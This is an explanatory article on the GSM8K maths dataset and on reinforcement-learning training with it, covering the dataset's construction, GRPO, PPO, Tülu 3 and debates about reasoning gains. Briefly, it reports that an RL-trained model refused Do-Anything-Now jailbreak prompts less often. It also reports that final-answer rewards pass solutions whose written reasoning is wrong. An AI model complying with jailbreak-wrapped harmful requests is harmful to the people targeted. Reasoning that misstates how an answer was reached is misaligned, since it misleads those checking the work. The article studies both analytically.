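# GSM8K as a training set for reinforcement learning, and its effects on what models do elsewhere

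## What GSM8K contains and why it was made

GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, is a set of 8,792 arithmetic word problems in plain English, each with a worked solution and a numerical answer. OpenAI published it in 2021 to test language models, the programs behind chatbots. Strong models now solve more than nine in ten of the problems, so GSM8K has lost most of its use as a test. Researchers still often start with it when they try reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and a program rewards the correct ones. They disagree about what this training does to a model, including whether the model still refuses dangerous requests and whether people can trust its written reasoning.

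### Language models in brief

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To produce writing, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, the developer sets the parameters by running the model over a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusting them so that the token that came next in the text receives a higher probability.

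Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a maths question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions. Testers therefore put a few solved examples before the question so that the model continues with an answer. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones.

The plainest form of further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Somebody collects questions with good answers, and the training makes the model more likely to reproduce those answers token by token. For a problem *x* and a given solution made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the usual procedure lowers the quantity

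L = − Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the solution. Nothing in the formula concerns correctness. It measures how closely the model's predictions match the wording on the page, and a slip in the given solution counts as something to learn, just like a sound step.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it in later steps. A model that must answer immediately has no written results to work from.

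### Writing and checking the problems

In 2021 even the largest models did badly at math problems that take several steps. A model writes its solution from left to right and, at that time, could not go back to correct itself, so one wrong step usually made the rest of the solution wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues created GSM8K to study this failure (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) because they found the existing problem sets unsuitable. AQuA-RAT had 100,000 problems, but many came from the same templates and the written solutions were poor. MATH was so far beyond the models of the day that progress on it was hard to measure. ASDiv was varied and clean but had only 2,300 problems. They designed GSM8K to be larger than ASDiv and far easier than MATH, with every problem solvable by a bright middle-school pupil.

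Freelancers hired through the website Upwork wrote the first thousand problems. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the writers for the rest. According to Surge AI, OpenAI asked for problems that take 2 to 8 steps to solve and use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with calculations easy enough to do in one's head. The answer had to be a single whole number, with any unit named in the question, and writers could not use the same setting twice. A qualified writer reviewed each newcomer's first five problems before the newcomer joined the team.

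OpenAI also offered the writers starter questions generated by GPT-3, its language model at the time, but these were not much help. One was to find John's favourite number, given only that it was the square root of George's least favourite number. Most writers found it easier to start from scratch.

Variety mattered because a model can do well on a repetitive test by recognising a template and filling in the numbers. Surge AI therefore computed a similarity score for every pair of problems and discarded those that were too similar. In one discarded pair, one problem was about the prices of bottles of soda and water and the other about the prices of pens and pencils, but both had the same structure. This filtering makes a score on the test problems more meaningful than a score on a set full of near-copies, though the problems may still share subtler patterns because only a few hired writers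 wrote them.

To check correctness, the team had each problem solved again by workers who had not written it, and repaired or discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. The fault was often in the wording rather than the arithmetic. In one problem, Nathan adds half of the 14 blankets in his closet to his bed, and each blanket warms him by 3 degrees. The answer is 21 if the bed was bare and 24 if it already had a blanket. After the repairs, Cobbe and colleagues checked a smaller sample again and found that contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. They estimated that this was the share with serious errors or ambiguities, which is why people usually say that fewer than 2% of the problems are broken. They added that subtler errors might be more common.

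The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, gives the exact split as 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Developers are supposed to train only on the training problems. This is hard to ensure because the test problems are public, and copies of them can end up in the web text used for pre-training.

### One problem in full

In one sample problem from the paper, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. In the afternoon she sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon, and she has 24 gallons left. The question is how much she earned from the sale.

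| What the solution works out | Calculation |
|---|---|
| This morning's milk | 68 − 18 = 50 gallons |
| Milk from all three milkings | 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons |
| Milk sold | 200 − 24 = 176 gallons |
| Revenue | 3.50 × 176 = 616 dollars |

The arithmetic is easy except for the last multiplication. The main difficulty is seeing that the solver must first find a quantity the problem doesn't state, and that yesterday's milk counts towards today's stock. A solver who overlooks yesterday's milk can do every sum correctly and still get the wrong answer.

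In the data file, the solution is a few English sentences with the calculations marked inside them. The first step, for example, contains the string `<<68-18=50>>50`. OpenAI added these marks after contractors wrote the solutions, using fixed rules and a fine-tuned model, because its language models kept getting simple arithmetic wrong. Whenever a model produced such a mark during a test, a calculator evaluated the expression and put the result after the equals sign.

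The final line of the solution is the part that matters most for later uses of the dataset:

`#### 616`

A program can find the four hash marks, read the number after them and compare it with the model's answer. Oumi, a code library for training models, does this and also adds an instruction to each problem telling the model to put its final answer after the same marks. The comparison is simple because every answer was meant to be a whole number. Nobody has to read the solutions, and checking thousands of attempts takes almost no computing time.

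The program grades correctly only if the stored number is right, however, and one of the three sample problems printed in the paper has a wrong one. Tina buys 36 cans of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total and gets 11 left over. A model that reasons correctly will therefore be marked wrong. An error rate of about 2% does little harm to a comparison between a model that scores 20% and one that scores 50%, but it matters a good deal once every model scores above 90%.

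### The 2021 experiments

Cobbe and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 models of several sizes, chiefly 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, for 20 passes over the training problems. The larger model did much better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extending the trend in a straight line, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, some 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. They called the extrapolation naive, and the estimate proved far too high. *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80% with small models by training them on a large synthetic set of similar problems and adding a second model to choose among their solutions. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, report 80.52% for a one-billion-parameter base model trained on mathematical data. The later work changed the training data and the method, both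 of which the original trend held fixed.

The fine-tuned models' mistakes were often about what the numbers meant. In one problem, Bob divides $27,000 among 3 schools to buy books, at $500 for every 100 books, and the right answer is 1,800 books per school. The 6-billion-parameter model divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54, treated this as the number of books, and divided it by 3 to get 18. Both divisions were correct, but the model didn't account for each $500 buying 100 books.

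The team also tested whether writing out the steps helped the model solve problems. When they fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The model and problems were the same in both cases, so about three quarters of its correct answers can fairly be attributed to writing out the solution. The result does not show that the written steps were always an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

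The paper's main proposal was the verifier, a second language model that estimates the probability that a proposed solution to a problem is correct. The team first fine-tuned a model, the generator, with only two passes through the training problems. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. The team trained the verifier on these labels. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 candidate solutions and the system returned the one the verifier ranked highest.

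With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model and its verifier slightly outscored the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues described the gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to generate and score a hundred solutions to every test problem. OpenAI reported in its announcement that its system scored 55% on a test where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60%.

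The generator was limited to two passes because more training made its attempts too alike. With more passes, it kept improving when it had one attempt at each problem, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell. A verifier can pick out a correct solution only if the generator has written one. Scores rose as the generator wrote more candidates per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall, probably because a larger set contains more wrong solutions that happen to get a high rating.

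Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their labels. A program that checks only the final number will mark a solution correct even if its reasoning is faulty. They printed an example in which the verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a wrong explanation. The low score counted as an error under the labels, even though the explanation justified it. Cobbe and colleagues had no count of how often faulty solutions were marked correct. The same check of the final answer is now the standard reward when researchers use GSM8K for reinforcement learning.

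By 2026 even base models do well on the test. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports scores from 90.8% to 92.6% for three base models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each given eight solved examples before the question. The training problems remain in use because they are short, a program can mark them, and a small model still has room to improve on them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, used them to study training algorithms on a model with 360 million parameters. Verma's handbook on this kind of training, *What Broke & Why* (2026), calls GSM8K its "Hello-World", after the trivial first program that beginners write in a new programming language.

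## How reinforcement learning on GSM8K works

Cobbe and colleagues checked final answers to label training data for their verifier. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same check to train the model that writes the solutions, making attempts that reach the correct answer more likely. This training does not use the dataset's worked solutions, so the model can reach the answer in its own way.

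### One training step

Most recent work with GSM8K uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each training step begins with a batch of problems. The program adds an instruction to each problem, asking the model to reason first and then give its final answer in a set format. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, often 4 or 8 and sometimes as many as 64. The solutions differ because the program picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities.

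Next, the program finds the answer in each solution. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) takes the first number after the four hash marks, or the last number in the text if the marks are missing. The second rule matters early in training, when a model may solve a problem but not follow the required format.

A correct answer then earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Some researchers add a small reward for format. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, give an extra 0.1 when the reasoning and the answer are each in the correct tags. Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2025), in *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, give 0.05 for using the hash marks but cap the total at 1, so the bonus only changes the reward for wrong answers.

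The reward alone doesn't tell the training how hard to push. Solving a problem that the model always solves is no news, while solving one that it nearly always fails is worth reinforcing. GRPO therefore compares each solution with the others in its group. The result is the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the reward for solution *i*.

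Take the problem about Mrs. Lim's cows, and suppose the model writes 8 solutions. Two of them reach 616 dollars. The other six go wrong in various ways: one forgets yesterday's milk and gets 91 dollars, another forgets the 24 gallons left over and gets 700. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct solutions and lowers it for the tokens in the other six. (Code that divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation gets slightly smaller numbers, +1.62 and −0.54.)

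| Correct solutions out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training pushes a solution up most strongly when it is a rare success, and down most strongly when it is a rare failure. This can do harm when the answer stored in GSM8K is wrong. If none of the 8 solutions matches the wrong answer, they all get 0 and the problem does no harm. If one matches, it receives the largest advantage in the table, and training pushes down the other seven, which may have been right.

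Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward. Suppose all 8 solutions are wrong, but 4 of them earn a format bonus of 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the group had solved the problem. A format reward much smaller than the reward for a correct answer can therefore drive much of the early training of a weak model.

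Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a wrong solution to the milk problem correctly works out that this morning's milking gave 50 gallons, the update lowers the probability of that step along with the mistake. This mostly averages out over many samples, since sound steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Process rewards address the problem more directly by scoring each step separately.

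### The GRPO objective

Written with the symbols from the formula for supervised fine-tuning, the quantity that GRPO tries to increase is

J = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

where

ρᵢₜ = p(yᵢₜ) / p′(yᵢₜ)

Dᵢₜ = p₀(yᵢₜ) / p(yᵢₜ) − log [ p₀(yᵢₜ) / p(yᵢₜ) ] − 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Average over training problems and over the solutions sampled for them |
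| G | Number of solutions in the group |
| nᵢ | Number of tokens in solution *i* |
| yᵢₜ | Token number *t* of solution *i* |
| p | Probability of that token under the model as it is now, given the problem and the earlier tokens |
| p′ | The same probability under the model as it was when it wrote the solutions |
| p₀ | The same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before the training |
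| ρᵢₜ | How much more or less likely the token has become since sampling |
| Aᵢ | Advantage of solution *i* |
| ε | How far ρ may move from 1 before clipping takes effect, for example 0.2 |
| Dᵢₜ | Estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model |
| β | Strength of the KL penalty |

Sampling is slow, so a training program may use the same batch of solutions for several updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the solutions, and the ratio ρ measures how much each token's probability has changed. Clipping keeps the model from changing too much based on one batch. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct solution had a probability of 0.30 at sampling, which has since risen to 0.39. The ratio is 1.3, above the limit of 1.2, so the token no longer contributes to the update. In a wrong solution, a token stops contributing once its ratio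 falls below 0.8. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping applies only when the probability has moved in the intended direction. If a token in a correct solution has become less likely by accident, the update can still raise its probability.

When the program uses each batch only once, ρ equals 1 at the moment of the update and clipping does nothing, as Dwyer and colleagues point out. The update can still change the model because ρ depends on the parameters. Without the penalty, the update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the model's own solutions, except that each solution's contribution is multiplied by its advantage. This makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. The original GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* also made a single update per batch.

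The factor 1/nᵢ gives every solution equal weight regardless of length, so each token in a wrong solution of 300 tokens gets a third of the penalty it would get in one of 100 tokens. Chen and colleagues use DAPO, a later variant that averages over tokens instead.

The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. D is zero when the model and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.8, the ratio p₀/p is 0.625 and D is 0.625 + 0.470 − 1, or about 0.095. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, so the penalty subtracts about 0.004 from the token's contribution, which is tiny compared with an advantage of 1.73. The penalty restrains the model mainly when many small changes add up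 or a few tokens change a lot.

The penalty also does not measure side effects outside the training problems, because the average in the formula runs only over those problems. If training changes how the model answers a request for medical advice or for help with a crime, D does not include that change. A model that stays close to its starting point on arithmetic will probably stay fairly close elsewhere too, but the objective does not guarantee this.

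### Where learning stops

When the solutions in a group are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Such a group contributes nothing except the KL penalty, if there is one, which pulls the model back towards the reference model.

On GSM8K, strong models run into the second case, where every attempt in a group succeeds. If a model had a 95% chance of solving each problem, all 8 attempts would succeed about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and two thirds of the sampling would be wasted. In practice the waste is greater, because problems differ in difficulty. A model that averages 95% usually solves most problems every time and fails a few almost every time. Larger groups would reduce the waste to about 4% with 64 samples and the same uniform 95%, but each problem would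 need eight times as many samples.

Weak models often get every solution in a group wrong. In *L20-Edu-135M*, Li (2026) trained a language model with 135 million parameters from scratch on a single graphics card, then applied GRPO with GSM8K's exact-answer reward. Before GRPO, the model solved 24 of the 1,319 test problems, or 1.8%. Afterward, it solved 21 in a run that allowed solutions of up to 192 tokens and 16 in a separate run that allowed 320. If the model had a 1.8% chance of solving each problem, about 86% of groups of 8 solutions would contain no correct one. Many of the correct solutions may also be lucky guesses, which teach the model little about arithmetic.

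Li offers the lack of positive rewards only as a hypothesis, and lists poor training settings, trouble with extracting answers and ordinary variation between runs as alternatives. There is some support for the extraction problem, since the program found an answer in only 75.6% of the model's solutions after the 320-token run. Each result also comes from one run, and a difference of 8 problems out of 1,319 is small enough to arise by chance. The experiment shows that the training failed to help this model, but is weaker evidence that the training harmed it. Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K solutions did no better, ending at 21, so the model may have been too weak for the task under either method.

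### Expert iteration, PPO and the origin of GRPO

GRPO is one of several ways to update a model using graded solutions. The simplest is expert iteration. The model writes many solutions to every training problem, and a program removes the wrong ones and the duplicates. Supervised fine-tuning on only the remaining solutions produces a better model, which writes the next set.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older than GRPO. It uses the same ratio and clipping, but computes advantages using a second network, the value model, which estimates at each token how much reward the solution is likely to earn from there. A token has a positive advantage when the outcome is better than the value model predicted.

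In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on GSM8K using Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first trained each model on the dataset's worked solutions. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per training problem in each round and restarted fine-tuning from the original model every time, which they found crucial for the best results. For PPO, they sampled 4 solutions per problem and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The table gives the share of test problems solved in a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 96 attempts.

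| Training | One attempt, 7B | One attempt, 13B | 96 attempts, 7B | 96 attempts, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Then expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| Then PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |

Expert iteration, the simplest method, performed best after only two rounds. This shows that PPO, the more elaborate algorithm, had no large advantage on these problems, but not that expert iteration has the better update rule, because the two recipes also differed in the number of samples and in how randomly they picked tokens. Havrilla and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. First, PPO tends to do well in unpredictable environments, whereas here the next state is always just the text so far plus the new token. Second, the models explored very little. The share of problems solved in 96 attempts levelled off early in training, and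 the models rarely found solutions much different from those they could already produce after supervised fine-tuning.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that longer supervised fine-tuning improved single attempts but made a hundred attempts too alike. With reinforcement learning, the last two columns show that accuracy in one attempt and in many attempts rose together. Havrilla and colleagues attribute this to the data, because supervised fine-tuning repeats one solution per problem, while reinforcement learning trains on the varied solutions that the model keeps writing. Also rewarding PPO for matching the intermediate steps of the reference solution didn't help. The smaller model then got 43% in one attempt and 71% in 96, both slightly below PPO with the final-answer reward alone.

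One round of expert iteration samples 96 solutions for each of 7,473 problems, or about 717,000 in total. This is consistent with the paper's abstract, which gives the number of samples needed as up to about a million, but not with its introduction, which gives it as a few thousand.

PPO uses a value model to predict the reward. This model is typically about as large as the one being trained, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation required. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which removes the value model and estimates the expected reward on each problem by averaging the rewards of a group of sampled answers.

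DeepSeek tested the algorithm on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on 776,000 mathematical examples. The reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. That is nearly ten times the number of training problems in the two sets. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test outside the reinforcement learning data, though the supervised stage had included Chinese school problems.

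DeepSeek trained a separate reward model to score the solutions in this run, much as OpenAI had trained its verifier. People often cite the run as the start of RLVR with GRPO, even though the reward did not come from an answer check. The paper presents the KL penalty as a guard against solutions drifting, under enough training, towards whatever the reward model scores too highly. An exact comparison with a stored number leaves much less room for this drift, which may be one reason later researchers have been willing to drop the penalty.

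### Tülu 3

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of openly documented models built at the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They finished with reinforcement learning, using PPO rather than GRPO.

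The last stage used 29,946 prompts: all 7,473 from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 from the MATH training set, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can check. Each GSM8K prompt began with eight solved examples to encourage the model to write out its reasoning. A correct answer received a reward of 10, a wrong answer received 0, and a response that never finished received a penalty of 10.

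The table compares the models before and after this stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable constraints, MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a misconception. The safety score averages six tests of whether the model refuses unsafe requests. Two of them also test whether it answers harmless requests that look unsafe or come in a suspicious form.

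| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The smaller model improved on all three kinds of task in the training mixture, and most on GSM8K. The larger 70B model did not improve on GSM8K. Lambert and colleagues think it was already close to the ceiling. That is consistent with all-correct groups giving no training signal when rewards are normalised within groups, although PPO does not normalise this way. The 70B model also moved very little from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, probably because of a lower learning rate (the size of each parameter change).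 One would therefore expect only small changes elsewhere.

The 8B model's safety score fell by 1.7 points, mostly because of one test. On Do-Anything-Now, which wraps harmful requests in prompts meant to prevent refusals, the score fell from 69.7 to 62.0, or about 23 of 300 prompts. Scores on two other sets of jailbreak prompts fell by 1.5 and 2.3 points. On HarmBench, which makes harmful requests more plainly, the score rose from 94.4 to 94.7. The model therefore refused plain requests about as often as before, but refused jailbreak prompts somewhat less often.

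The comparison doesn't show that GSM8K caused this drop in safety. GSM8K problems made up a quarter of the prompts, and half of the prompts trained the model to satisfy constraints stated in an instruction, which seems at least as likely to make a model more compliant. The comparison also uses only one final model of each size, chosen from many checkpoints, and the 8B model was chosen for its overall performance on MATH and IFEval. The 8B model's safety score had already fallen much further in the preference stage, from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 after DPO.

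Lambert and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in trial runs on GSM8K alone, with about 13 passes over the training problems. Weaker penalties let the model move further from its starting point. As it moved away, its GSM8K score could still improve, but its average over all the tests typically fell, although in one set of runs the model that had moved furthest had the highest average. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K, above the released model's 87.6, but tended to do worse on other tests. Pushing harder on GSM8K can therefore lower scores on other tests, and the KL penalty is one way to limit the drop.

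The final 8B run in Tülu 3 used a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05. This is not comparable with the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, because the two methods apply the penalty at different points. Tülu 3 subtracts it from the reward, where a correct answer is worth 10. GRPO, the method used in *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts it after rewards have been divided by their standard deviation, when a typical advantage is around 1.

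### Typical settings in 2026

By 2026, GSM8K experiments were usually smaller and simpler than either of these. The table compares the earlier runs with three later ones.

| Work | Model | Algorithm | Solutions per problem | Reward for a correct answer | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B | GRPO | 64 | Score from a reward model | 0.04 |
| Lambert and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | PPO | – | 10 | 0.05 |
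| Dwyer and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B | GRPO and a variant | 4 | 1 (format bonus of 0.05, total capped at 1) | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO (DAPO variant) | 8 | 1, plus 0.1 for format | 0 |
| Lanpouthakoun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | GRPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |

None of the three later runs uses a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues say that it brings minimal benefit and requires keeping the reference model in memory. A popular Hugging Face library for this kind of training also leaves it out by default, by setting β to 0. Leaving it out is reasonable if the only goal is a higher GSM8K score. But the penalty is the only term in the objective that discourages drift, so studies of how the training affects the rest of the model may get different results with and without it.

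These runs need little compute. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues train on each problem once, in batches of 32, and sample 4 solutions per problem. The whole run uses about 30,000 solutions and 230 updates, and the smaller model needs only one GPU. Chen and colleagues use only 500 of the training problems. By contrast, the final 8B run for Tülu 3 took 65 hours on eight GPUs.

The gains are still large when training starts from a base model. In experiments by Lanpouthakoun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the test problems rose from 24.8% to as much as 68.2%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B's rose from 13.5% to as much as 52.7%. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required format.

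Chen and colleagues print samples from different points in training. The question is how old Jerry will be in 3 years if he is now twice as old as he was 5 years ago, and the answer is 13. After 50 updates, Llama-3.1-8B puts its text between the right tags but writes a story in which Jerry walks into a room pounding on the doorframe. After 150, it sets up an equation and solves it. After 500, it gives the answer in three short sentences. Over the same run, the longest solutions shrank from the limit of 1,024 tokens to around 200. The sample from update 300 contains a wrong equation, which would make Jerry 5 years old, but then says that he is 10 and will be 13. Cobbe and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness in their labels, which could mark a solution as correct even when its reasoning was wrong.

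A learning rate four times as high ruined the run. The reward collapsed to nearly zero, and the model ended up writing the word "total" over and over. In another run with an even higher rate, the model produced answers of about two tokens. Supervised fine-tuning is more forgiving, at least of a rate that is too low, which mostly just slows training. Anyone who sees a model get worse after reinforcement learning on GSM8K therefore has to rule out a badly chosen learning rate before blaming the data or the reward.

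These three papers use GSM8K as a quick trial in which any learning shows up within a few hundred updates, rather than mainly to study arithmetic. Chen and colleagues studied how the best learning rate depends on the size of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained in place of the whole model. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested adapters that act only while the model reads the prompt, which makes it cheaper to serve many customised models at once. Dwyer and colleagues proposed a replacement for clipping.

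A weak baseline can make the results of such trials misleading. Dwyer and colleagues propose a method that blends the new probabilities with the old ones instead of clipping the ratio. It took Qwen2.5-0.5B to 39.7% on the test problems, compared with 28.6% for supervised fine-tuning and 17.6% for GRPO with clipping and two updates per batch. But plain GRPO with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, reached 40.7%. Dwyer and colleagues report both GRPO comparisons, and argue that their method's advantage over the one-update version is that its solutions are clearer and more concise.

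Single results can also be erratic. When Lanpouthakoun and colleagues trained standard adapters of three sizes on Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reached 67.0%, one eight times as large reached 53.5%, and the largest reached 64.7%. The adapters' sizes do not explain the dip in the middle. Starting scores also vary between papers. Dwyer and colleagues, who cut solutions off at 128 tokens during training, measured the untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B at 8.3%, while Lanpouthakoun and colleagues, who allowed 2,048, measured it at 13.5%. Gains of a few points therefore cannot be compared directly across papers.

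## The main views on what this training does to a model

Researchers agree that reinforcement learning can raise a model's GSM8K score, but disagree about what else it changes. They dispute whether the model reasons better, just uses what it already knew more reliably, or has improved less than its score suggests. They also disagree about how the training affects the model's conduct, chiefly whether it still refuses harmful requests. Many of the arguments rest on studies of supervised fine-tuning or other mathematical data, so they apply only indirectly to reinforcement learning on GSM8K.

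Much of the dispute about ability concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is about 92%.

### Practice builds reasoning that carries over

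A model usually has to get every step right to solve a problem with several steps, so its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances on each step. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) base their case for practice on this fact. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem about 0.2% of the time and will probably fail in all of 128 attempts. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it will solve the problem about 17% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

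Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because they define ability by what a model can solve. If a model fails no matter how many times it is sampled, they count the ability as absent, even if the model can do each step separately. They accept that the training may add no new knowledge.

One view is that training on GSM8K prepares a model for harder problems. GSM8K problems take 2 to 8 steps, so even a modest model earns some rewards, and many of the same steps recur in longer problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies multiplication with numbers of different lengths. The model learns the easier problems first, and these help it with harder ones if the difficulty rises smoothly, but after a large jump in difficulty it may make no progress for a long time. If the same holds for GSM8K, it would be a first stage of training, and its value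 would depend partly on what the model practises next.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning beyond mathematics and leave most other behaviour unchanged, because the model learns from its own solutions instead of somebody else's wording. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning, both on mathematics harder than GSM8K. Only the reinforcement learning version also improved on tasks that need little reasoning.

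### The reward selects what the model already does

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current RLVR does not lead language models to discover new strategies, as reinforcement learning did for programs that play Go. A language model starts with many behaviours from pre-training, and RLVR can reward only solutions that the model writes. Whatever the training reinforces must therefore have been possible for the model already.

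Yue and colleagues test whether training adds ability using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. A base model may do badly in a single attempt because it finds the right approach only occasionally. If training had added ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even in hundreds of attempts. Instead, they report that models trained on GSM8K and MATH lead when k is small, but the base models overtake them when k is large. They concede that with an astronomical number of attempts even random text would contain the answer, so the test is meaningful only at practical values of k. They also read some of the successful solutions to check that the base model was not just guessing.

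An invented example with two problems shows how average accuracy can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 26% | 48% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 56% |

Training has made the model much better at A, but the model now almost never succeeds on B, as it occasionally did before. The reward favours this change because it depends only on average success.

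Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, support the same view with experiments on small models whose pre-training data they controlled. This mathematical data included solutions in recognisable styles, some written as code and some in ordinary English. During reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the models soon wrote nearly all their solutions in one of these styles. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns from pre-training.

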